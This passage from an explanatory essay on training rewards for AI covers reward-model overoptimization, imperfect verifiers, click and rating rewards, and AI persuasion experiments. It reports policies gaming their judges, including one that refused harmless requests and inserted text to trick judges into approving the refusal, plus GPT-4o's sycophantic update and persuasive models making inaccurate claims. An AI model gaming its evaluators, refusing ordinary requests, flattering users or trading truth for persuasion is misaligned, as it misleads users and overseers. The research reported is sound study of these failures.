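Gao and colleagues tracked how far optimization had moved the model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting point. This takes the answers the optimized model gives and averages the logarithm of how many times likelier it is to give them than the original model was. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n selection the formula is

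KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive it, we rank all possible answers by proxy score on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single sampled answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of n falls at position u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so selection makes an answer at u n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected answers gives log n from the factor n and −(n − 1)/n from the factor uⁿ⁻¹.

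The result is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,024, so taking 64 times as many samples only about triples it. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, the true divergence is zero however large n is.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the change in gold score, R:

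best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n curve, α determines how steeply the gold score rises at first and β how soon it turns down. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence, nats | Change in gold score |
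|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 16 answers achieves 90% of the possible improvement, and choosing from 60,000 does worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimization could go further before the gold score fell. More training data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization because it started better, but it didn't exploit the proxy more than a smaller one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without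 a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues suggest that α and β reflect different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score were the true score plus independent random noise with the same variance. High scores would then be partly due to luck, and only half of the apparent improvement would be real. But if the noise were well-behaved, the true score would never fall. They therefore attribute the fall mainly to β, which they link to the proxy's failures on answers unlike those it was trained on.

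### Sampling with a fallible checker

Selection also has a limit when the judge only passes or fails each answer. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 1% of its attempts, and the judge passes every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the judge passes 100 right answers and 198 wrong ones. Only about 34% of the accepted answers are right, and further sampling doesn't change this share.

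Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability of submitting a right answer after N attempts, if the system chooses at random among the accepted ones:

S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the probability that an attempt is right and passes, and s is the probability that it passes at all. In the example, a is 0.01 and s is 0.0298.

| Attempts | Success with a perfect checker | Success with this checker |
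|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 31.9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 33.6% |

For the first ten attempts, the flawed checker is almost as good as a perfect one. After that, more computation keeps producing more solutions with the perfect checker, as it did when AlphaProof used Lean, but results with the flawed checker stop improving. Iyengar shows a similar gap in real data. Given enough samples, a small Llama model produced at least one right answer to 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time.

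A second checker could help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If each passed 2% of wrong answers, both would pass a wrong answer only 0.04% of the time, and the share of right answers among those accepted would rise from 34% to 96%. If the second checker made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share would stay at 34%. Real judges share many mistakes. In one data set that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight language-model judges.

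A majority vote among such judges can even be worse than a single judge. Suppose half of all answers are right, and each judge passes 90% of those. Of the wrong answers, 60% are plausible enough to fool 60% of judges, and the rest fool none. A single judge then passes 36% of wrong answers, and 71% of the answers it accepts are right. A very large panel voting by majority passes every right answer and every plausible wrong one, so only 62.5% of the answers it accepts are right. Iyengar found that adding judges lowered precision in this way on a mathematics benchmark but not on a science one.

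Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the ceiling with programming problems. They kept sampling until a program passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran a much more thorough set on it. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

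Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the tests but were wrong. Some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling, because too many of their accepted programs were wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they ignored the computation used. With a penalty four times the benefit of a correct program, it was five or fewer for all four models they examined. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so further attempts went mostly to hard problems, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

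### Random and systematic errors in training

Training can tolerate a surprising amount of random error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs and corrupted its rewards. For each group of attempts at a problem, the software reversed all the test results with probability p, turning passes into failures and failures into passes.

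These reversals weaken the signal without changing its average direction, as long as p is below 0.5. Randomly swapping wins and losses in AlphaZero's training would have the same effect. With p = 0.2, about 80 groups in 100 push the model in the right direction and 20 push it in the wrong one, so the average push is 1 − 2p, or 60%, of its normal strength.

Training with correct rewards raised the score from 48.7% to 89.0%. The trained model stayed within one percentage point of 89.0% at reward error rates up to 20%. It scored about two points lower at 30%, and much lower at 40% and above. The test had only 90 problems, and the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

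These errors changed from pass to pass, so a problem judged wrongly on one pass would probably be judged correctly on the next, whereas a wrong answer key repeats its error every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mathematics model with answer keys that were always wrong, and it scored 8–10% lower than with correct ones. The wrong keys were answers that the same model had produced earlier, so training rewarded it for repeating its own typical mistakes. Earlier studies had reported much smaller losses from data that was supposedly all wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of its answers were right.

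Zhu and Kang's title is stronger than their results at low error rates, since accuracy fell by only 1.5% when 10% of the keys were wrong. But real data can contain far more errors. They had to correct 62% of the 600 examples they checked from a popular set of database questions, and models trained on the uncorrected versions were 5–12% less accurate. In their mathematics experiments, several algorithms meant to compensate for noisy rewards did no better than the basic method.

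A judge that makes the same kind of mistake on many problems can do more damage, because the policy can learn to produce that mistake everywhere. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the real tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. The small judge recognized more than 90% of correct results, but it also accepted too many wrong ones. They ran each version only once, but the small judge's run closely resembles Gao and colleagues' curves.

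Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, tested a dozen judges by using them to train small models on medical, legal and financial questions with expert-written rubrics. Three leading models graded the results. Two low-cost judges came within an average of one and three points of the best judge tested, and cut the estimated cost of grading by about 99% compared with the leading models. The cheaper of the two was 6.2 points behind on one medical test.

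A judge's agreement with the leading models only roughly predicted how well it trained a policy. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had about the same agreement score, 0.76. Gemma was among the best judges for training an 8-billion-parameter policy, but Qwen3 8B, which was judging a copy of itself, left the policy worse than before training. This may be because the judge and the policy had the same blind spots, though the study did not test this. The study also did not look specifically for biases that a policy could exploit, and its training runs lasted only about 100 steps.

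We therefore need to qualify premise 2 of the argument against search and learning, which is that the loop improves a policy only as far as the scores are right. Random errors in the scores mostly slow learning down, and more attempts can make up for them. If the errors are systematic, they change what the policy learns, and further attempts make the problem worse.

### When the policy fools the gold judge too

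Longer training runs show what a policy can do with such errors. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then used these smaller judges to train three policies for up to 1,200 steps.

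When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, every policy eventually gamed them. Most policies got close to the maximum score from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the largest judge, which had 14 billion parameters. On ordinary answers, these judges had agreed with the gold judge almost as well as judges that reasoned did.

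When judges were trained to reason in the same way as the gold judge, the gold judge's marks kept rising too, but Liu and colleagues found that one policy had earned them by learning to fool both judges. In all 100 examples they inspected, it refused a harmless request and added text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against this didn't help. The same policy, built on a fairly weak 8-billion-parameter model, also won about 90% of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

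The policy learned this strategy on its own. Its scores from the gold judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, presumably once it had found something that worked. The much shorter runs in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* might have ended before anything similar could happen. The result also shows a weakness of experiments that use one model to stand for the truth. If the policy can fool that model as well, over-optimization looks like success, although in this case people who read the answers noticed the problem immediately.

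### What the remedies achieve

An ensemble of judges can help. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues found that it helped when training ignored the answers on which two judges disagreed most. But an ensemble of judges, like an ensemble of world models, can't catch mistakes that all its members share, and the answers that fooled six of eight judges suggest that such mistakes are common.

Another remedy is to keep training the judge on the policy's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. If developers divide training into k rounds and train a new judge for each, the final gold score rises by

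β × d × log k

Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount, at least until the rounds become very short. The estimate assumes every new judge is as good as the first. DeepSeekMath-V2 updated its proof grader in this way and could eventually do so without human labels, but a judge of business plans would need new human opinions or real results in every round.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual penalty for moving far from the starting point, measured by KL divergence, worked much like stopping early. It held the policy back but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The penalty also didn't prevent gaming in the experiments with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. Stopping early can work well, as the table for best-of-n selection suggests, but developers need a trustworthy measure of quality to know when to stop. Correcting for a known bias has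 limits too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a correction for length did not cure over-optimization and may have made it worse.

Better rubrics can leave less to the judge's discretion, but detailed criteria alone are not enough. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies still gamed a non-reasoning judge after it had received rubrics from the gold judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore let a program check as many criteria as possible. For a question about the time on a clock in a picture, a language model extracts the time stated in the answer, and a program compares it with the correct time. The language model sees neither the picture nor the correct time, so it can't fill in a time that the answer left out. A judge handles only the criteria that no program can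 check.

The method also gives an answer no reward if it fails an essential criterion. Under this rule, the medical answer that recommended a dangerous dose but scored 0.55 on its other merits would score zero. On 15 tests involving images, the method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than ordinary RLVR, depending on the training data. Its best result was 4.7 points above the untrained model. In separate checks, hiding the correct answer and using programs both reduced the number of bad answers that passed.

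This works best when a program can check a task's most important criteria. A program can confirm that a campaign plan stays within budget and meets filing deadlines, but a judge would still have to estimate how many votes the plan would win.

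## Clicks, purchases and ratings as rewards

A company that can show people something and record what they do doesn't need a judge to predict their reactions. Recommendation and advertising systems have learned from these recorded responses for years. They do so even though nobody has a simulator that reliably predicts which video a person will watch tonight, and no program can verify that a recommendation was right.

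### The loop on live traffic

On a video site, the loop has four steps:

1. The policy chooses a video for a viewer, usually with some randomness.
2. The software logs the choice and the response, such as a click or the minutes watched.
3. Training updates the policy using the log.
4. An A/B test randomly assigns some viewers to the new policy and others to the old one. If the new policy does better, it takes over and produces the next log.

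The site can't return a viewer to the moment before they saw a dull video, but it can partly make up for this by randomly assigning each viewer to one of two policies. Large groups formed this way are alike on average, so a clear difference in their behaviour must come from the policies. Dwarkesh Patel's condition that many attempts start from the same state therefore holds for the groups, though not for any single viewer.

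### Learning from a log

The log only contains responses to videos that the old policy chose. Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this by weighting each response. The weight is the probability that the new policy would make the same choice, divided by the probability that the old policy made it. Suppose the old policy showed a cooking video to 800 of 1,000 viewers and a football video to the other 200. Forty of the first group clicked, and 20 of the second. A new policy would show each video half the time:

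- Cooking: 40 clicks × 0.5/0.8 = 25
- Football: 20 clicks × 0.5/0.2 = 50
- Total: 25 + 50 = 75 clicks
- Estimated click rate: 75/1,000 = 7.5%, compared with 6% under the old policy

In this example, averaging the two click rates gives the same answer. The weights become useful when a policy chooses from millions of videos based on the viewer, because the software can weight each logged view without estimating a click rate for every pair of viewer and video.

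*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation of training without the weights. Ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old policy shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. A new policy trained on the raw log chooses items in proportion to their reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed them. It therefore picks the best item (10 × 1) as often as the worst (1 × 10), and picks items in the middle (5 × 6) most often. With the weights, it learns to pick the best item.

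The weighted estimate is right on average if the developers know the old policy's probabilities and the old policy had some chance of making every choice the new one might make. But it can be very noisy, as Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) note in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*. If the old policy had shown football to only one viewer in 1,000, each click on it would count as 500 clicks. Weights also multiply over a sequence of choices. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the whole sequence has a weight of 1,024.

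Matveev and colleagues, mostly at the Russian internet company VK, trained a music recommender on recorded listening sessions. The recommender earned 1 point when a listener liked a track and 0.1 when they heard it to the end. The researchers also trained a model to simulate listeners' responses. Their "doubly robust" estimate of points per session starts from this model's predictions and corrects them using the weighted log, so it is roughly right on average if either the model or the old policy's probabilities are accurate. By this estimate, their recommender earned more per session than ones trained to predict the next track.

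The recommender wasn't tested on live listeners, and offline gains don't always carry over. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, describes a training change that clearly raised the reward measured offline but made little difference in live use.

### The price of noise

Live tests need a lot of people. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give a common rule for the size of each group:

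n = 16σ²/δ²

Here δ is the difference the test should detect, and σ² is the variance of the measurement, which for a click rate p is p(1 − p). A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of δ and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Under this rule, telling a click rate of 2.0% from one of 2.1% takes 16 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.001², or roughly 310,000 viewers per version.

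Detecting a difference twice as large would take only about 80,000 viewers per version. Rare events require much larger tests. A shop would need over 6 million visitors per version to detect the same 5% relative improvement in a purchase rate of 0.1%. Repeat visits also increase the amount of data needed, because one person's visits tend to resemble each other. Zhou and colleagues at Apple describe a test that needed four weeks once they allowed for this, instead of the one week given by the standard formula.

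The result of a chess game is clear once the game ends. Comparing two closely matched programs still takes many games, but a computer can play them without human users.

Large platforms have enough users for tests of this size. YouTube has on the order of a billion users, so two groups of 310,000 are less than a thousandth of its audience. Most responses arrive within minutes, and a poor recommendation usually does little harm. A consultancy that makes 40 bids a year and wins half of them would need 80 years to find out whether a new style of proposal wins 55%, because the test requires 1,600 bids for each version.

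### YouTube's small gains

In the late 2010s, Google used reinforcement learning to train one of the programs that nominate videos for YouTube's pages. The reward depended on what viewers did over the following 4 to 10 hours, and a recommendation that the viewer didn't click earned nothing. Viewers' new responses entered the training data within a day. Because several programs chose videos at once, Google couldn't log the probability of each past recommendation, so it trained part of the network to estimate it.

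Google tested its main changes one after another:

| Change | Time spent watching | Videos watched |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing partly at random and training on the results | +0.07% | Not given |
| Weighting the log | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Adapting the weights to a page of several videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

Weighting the log also nearly tripled the share of nominations that the old policy had not favoured. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that these gains can't be added together, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test.

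Only a very large platform could detect such small effects. If the standard deviation of viewing time equals its average, the rule above requires about 33 million viewers per version to detect a change of 0.07%. Noise also affected training. Google capped the weights at about 20. When it raised the cap to about 150, viewing time fell by 0.52%, probably because the policy had learned too much from a few lucky responses.

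*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a later YouTube experiment that replaced a prediction of immediate engagement with an estimate of a viewer's total engagement over a period of days. The estimate is a value function, like AlphaZero's, but it is learned from records of real viewers instead of simulated games.

### An ad writer trained on clicks

Meta used similar feedback to train a language model that writes advertisements. Facebook advertisers often test several texts with the same picture and target audience, so Meta had many comparisons in which only the words differed. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on about 7 million such pairs of texts, treating the one with the higher click rate as preferred. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model,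 AdLlama, to write texts that the reward model scored highly.

On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with the higher click rate only about 57% of the time. Some of its apparent mistakes were probably errors in the data. Each text had at least 2,000 views, but with 2,000 views each, a text with a true click rate of 3.3% would show a higher click rate than one with a true rate of 3.1% only about 64% of the time. Training could also exploit flaws in the reward model. After a certain point, AdLlama's texts became repetitive or irrelevant even though their scores could still rise. The researchers used a second reward model and a small number of human ratings to decide which version to keep.

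The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024. Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an older model trained to imitate selected ads. Advertisers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for this increase is wide even in a test of this size, from about 1% to 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads. This gave Meta's software more to choose from when deciding which to show, so better writing may not explain the whole gain. AdLlama had learned only from old ads written by people, without any feedback on its own ads. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to reward purchases, but purchase data were too noisy.

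### Fifty emails

A more recent system at Meta tests the language model's own texts on real people. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite promotional emails. A small model trained on the advertiser's past A/B tests ranked the results, and the language model used the ranking to write improved versions. After human review, the researchers sent 40 of these emails and 10 written by people to a total of 5.1 million recipients in three batches. They divided the first batch of recipients equally among the emails, and in the later batches they sent more people the versions that seemed most likely to be the best.

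The best AI-written email had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one. In two further experiments, the lead was 46.7% and 36.2%. The top six emails in the main test were all AI-written, but the AI wrote four-fifths of the emails, so it would have taken all six places about 24% of the time if AI and human emails had been equally good. Only 22 of the 50 AI emails beat the average human email. Much of the advantage therefore came from testing many varied attempts and keeping the best, as FunSearch does with programs.

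The ranking model would have made a poor final choice. The email it ranked first finished 43rd out of 50 with real recipients, and none of the AI emails in its top ten beat the best human-written one. But its top 30 included five of the six AI emails that did, so it was useful for shortlisting emails, as long as real recipients' responses decided the winner.

Using the ranking model to revise the emails further didn't help either. In an offline test, a second model trained on different data ranked the texts from one round of revision above those from two or three. Lee and colleagues warn that their method may not suit smaller advertisers or goals that take a long time to measure. They report opens and similar responses, but not purchases.

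Other advertising systems include business results more directly. *RELATE* (2026) trains an ad writer with a reward that combines text quality, variety and conversion rate, the share of people who buy or take another desired action. *Interactor* (2026) tested AI-written descriptions in search ads for over 140,000 advertisers. Advertising revenue rose by 0.74%, and the share of descriptions that human reviewers gave the top grade rose by 7 percentage points. The system has handled most of the platform's traffic since late May.

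These results count against premise 4, that no stand-in is accurate enough to replace an exact verifier. Clicks and opens are noisy, but they are plentiful enough to improve a policy. But the improvements are narrow. Choosing an email that more people open is a much smaller task than deciding what a company should sell.

### What people click and what they want

A click accurately records what someone did, but it may not show what they wanted. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured this difference on Twitter. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets chosen by the site's ranking algorithm, which predicted actions such as replying and retweeting, and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether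 they wanted to see more like each one.

Overall, users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. A live test that measured only time would therefore have favoured the algorithm, even though users liked its political tweets less.

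Asking people what they want is an imperfect solution. Milli and colleagues also built a feed for each participant from the tweets that person said they valued most. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the participant's own opponents stayed about the same. The feed could draw on only about twenty tweets for each participant, so a real platform with more to choose from might do better.

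The study also measured only people's immediate reactions. It discusses work by Guess and colleagues, who found no significant effect of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms on political polarization within three months.

### The GPT-4o update

Ratings can reward the wrong behaviour, even though people give them more deliberately than clicks. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, three days after fully releasing it, because the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

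OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, involving memory and newer data, had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings were therefore probably only part of the cause.

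OpenAI's tests didn't stop the release. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured flattery. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the positive results from users.

The A/B test had much the same weakness as the new reward because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so flattery could improve both the test results and the training reward. More participants would have made the results more precise without correcting this bias. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure, and more things besides the model's answers can affect it.

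### Silver and Sutton's proposal

In the same month, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposed that AI should learn mainly from real-world signals. David Silver is the first author of the AlphaZero paper, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that systems like AlphaZero did not move beyond closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. They believe this is now becoming possible because AI agents can act on computers and observe the results over long periods.

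They argue mainly that human judges limit what an agent can learn. If an expert rates a plan before anyone has tried it, the agent can't discover a better plan that the expert fails to appreciate. They therefore want "grounded" rewards that measure consequences, such as heart rate, exam results, sales, profit or likes. People can provide grounded rewards too, for example by reporting how a cake tasted after eating it, rather than judging it from the recipe.

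Maximizing a single number could easily go wrong, so they suggest a reward with two levels. If a user asks for help getting fitter, a network combines measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and the agent learns from it. The user's occasional feedback then adjusts the network, so a small amount of feedback could guide a lot of independent learning. For example, if the agent kept recommending long walks to someone with a sore knee, their complaints could lead the network to give steps less weight.

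The email experiment strongly supports their point about judging in advance. The ranking model, trained on years of human behaviour, put the best email 19th, while the recipients' responses revealed which email was best. AdLlama's success also shows that such signals can improve a language model, even when very noisy.

The GPT-4o episode is a harder case for the proposal. A thumbs-up can be a grounded reward if the user wanted to be entertained. But users who want advice about leaving their job usually rate the answer before they have acted on it and seen the result. The two-level reward also treats user feedback as the ultimate goal, so a flattering agent could earn good ratings at the top level while the measurements below failed to improve.

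Silver and Sutton anticipate this objection. They argue that a bad reward can be corrected by trial and error, like a target that employees have learned to game, but they don't promise perfect results. OpenAI corrected its mistake within days, partly because of feedback after the release. But flattery is easy to notice, and OpenAI could restore the old model. A problem that users enjoy, or that takes years to appear, could last much longer.

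Silver and Sutton also list some signals that are easy to learn from and others that are very hard. Suppose students' exam marks have a standard deviation of 15 points. To detect a one-point improvement, a tutoring app would need 3,600 students per version, which is feasible for a popular app but not for a private tutor. Profit is even harder to learn from, because a company has one profit figure per quarter and there is no identical company that tried a different strategy. Silver and Sutton recognize part of this problem when they write that the time real-world trials take may naturally slow AI progress.

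An election campaign also gets only one final result, but it can show different messages to randomly chosen voters and then ask them what they think.

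## Persuasion measured by change of opinion

Researchers can score persuasion, a common example of a task that no program can score, by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities, did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). They recruited 76,977 British adults, most of whom talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions.

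### A before-and-after score

One position was that Britain should reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they supported it, how far they agreed that it was a bad idea, and how far they agreed that it would have good consequences. The second answer counts in reverse, so someone who answered 40, 70 and 35 would score 35, the average of 40, 30 and 35. The model then argued for the position in a text chat that lasted nine minutes on average, and participants answered the same questions again. A control group chatted about something non-political, such as cats or phones. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final scores.

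This evaluator meets several of the conditions for learning. It gives a graded score within minutes, and thousands of people can take part at once. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, as in an A/B test on a website. But individual answers are noisy, and a model can't restart a conversation with the same person to try a different opening. The study's 91,000 persuasive conversations also took about 13,700 hours of human time, which would cost over £160,000 at £12 an hour.

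### Size, prompts and training

The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the most advanced of early 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each change separately:

| Change | Gain in points | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 | 8.3 |
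| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, companies' finished models | 0.6 | 9.8 |

Model size mattered less than the table may suggest. Among the companies' finished models, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation.

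The prompt to use facts also worked better than prompts to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. A prompt based on deep canvassing, in which the persuader first listens at length, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

### Old conversations in place of live subjects

The reward model, which works like a value function for conversations, is the part of the study that most resembles a search-and-learning system. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations whose effects they already knew. They cut each conversation off after every turn and trained the model to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole one would be. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message and ratings, which helped prevent overfitting.

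In new conversations, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies to every message. The reward model scored each one, and the software sent only the one with the highest score. If a participant worried about heating bills, one reply might cite insulation grants and another might compare gas and electricity prices. Over a seven-turn conversation, the reward model scored at least 84 replies, of which the participant saw seven.

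The researchers then measured how much the new participants changed their minds. Using the reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, level with an older version of GPT-4o. Training open models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no significant gain.

This contradicts premise 4 of the argument against search and learning, that no stand-in is accurate enough. The reward model learned from one group of people, and the replies it chose persuaded a different group. However, picking the best of 12 replies is fairly mild optimization. Nobody trained a policy against this reward model for hundreds of steps, which is how policies in other experiments learned to fool their judges. The study also ran the loop only once, without training a new reward model on the new conversations. The gain was small for the companies' models,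 possibly because their candidate replies were too similar to leave much choice.

### More persuasive and less accurate

The opinion score doesn't reward a model for telling the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search check 466,769 claims, and its ratings on a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

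The effect reached 15.9 points with the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training. Those models made 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of under six claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its accuracy fell further but it became no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models making many claims eventually run out of reliable facts. If so, a developer could penalize false claims without losing much persuasive effect, at least when there are good arguments for the position. By contrast, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when instructed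 to use only accurate information.

### Debaters and canvassers

The evidence above doesn't show how models compare with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against four groups of human persuaders. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

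| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the AI's lead, measured within each experiment, from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

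When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its advantage disappeared and it tied with the coached ones. Before that, it had been sending 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The models were therefore more persuasive mainly because they could fit more claims into a conversation, about 37 instead of 12. This helps in a text chat, but it might not in a courtroom or a business meeting. The experiment's rules may also have exaggerated the advantage, because people couldn't paste in prepared answers.

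The AI also did better when real money was at stake. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Claude raised 21 pence more per person than the control group gave, and the canvassers raised 7 pence more.

### Changes that last and changes that matter

Most of the opinion change measured by an immediate survey fades. In the 2025 study, about 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. A follow-up to the experiments with debaters and canvassers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI still had a small lead on opinions, but about four and a half months after the donation experiment,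 neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

A change of opinion may also be the wrong target if the goal is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the prompt telling models to provide information about the issue, which changed opinions most, was the least effective of eight prompts at getting signatures.

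Across the eight prompts, the effects on opinions did not correlate significantly with the effects on signing. A weak relationship would be hard to detect among so few prompts, especially since they all worked about equally well for signing. Hackenburg and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to who responded. Opinions changed mostly among people who disagreed with the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A system trained on opinion scores could therefore learn to win over opponents when a campaign needs its supporters to vote.

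### The 2026 elections

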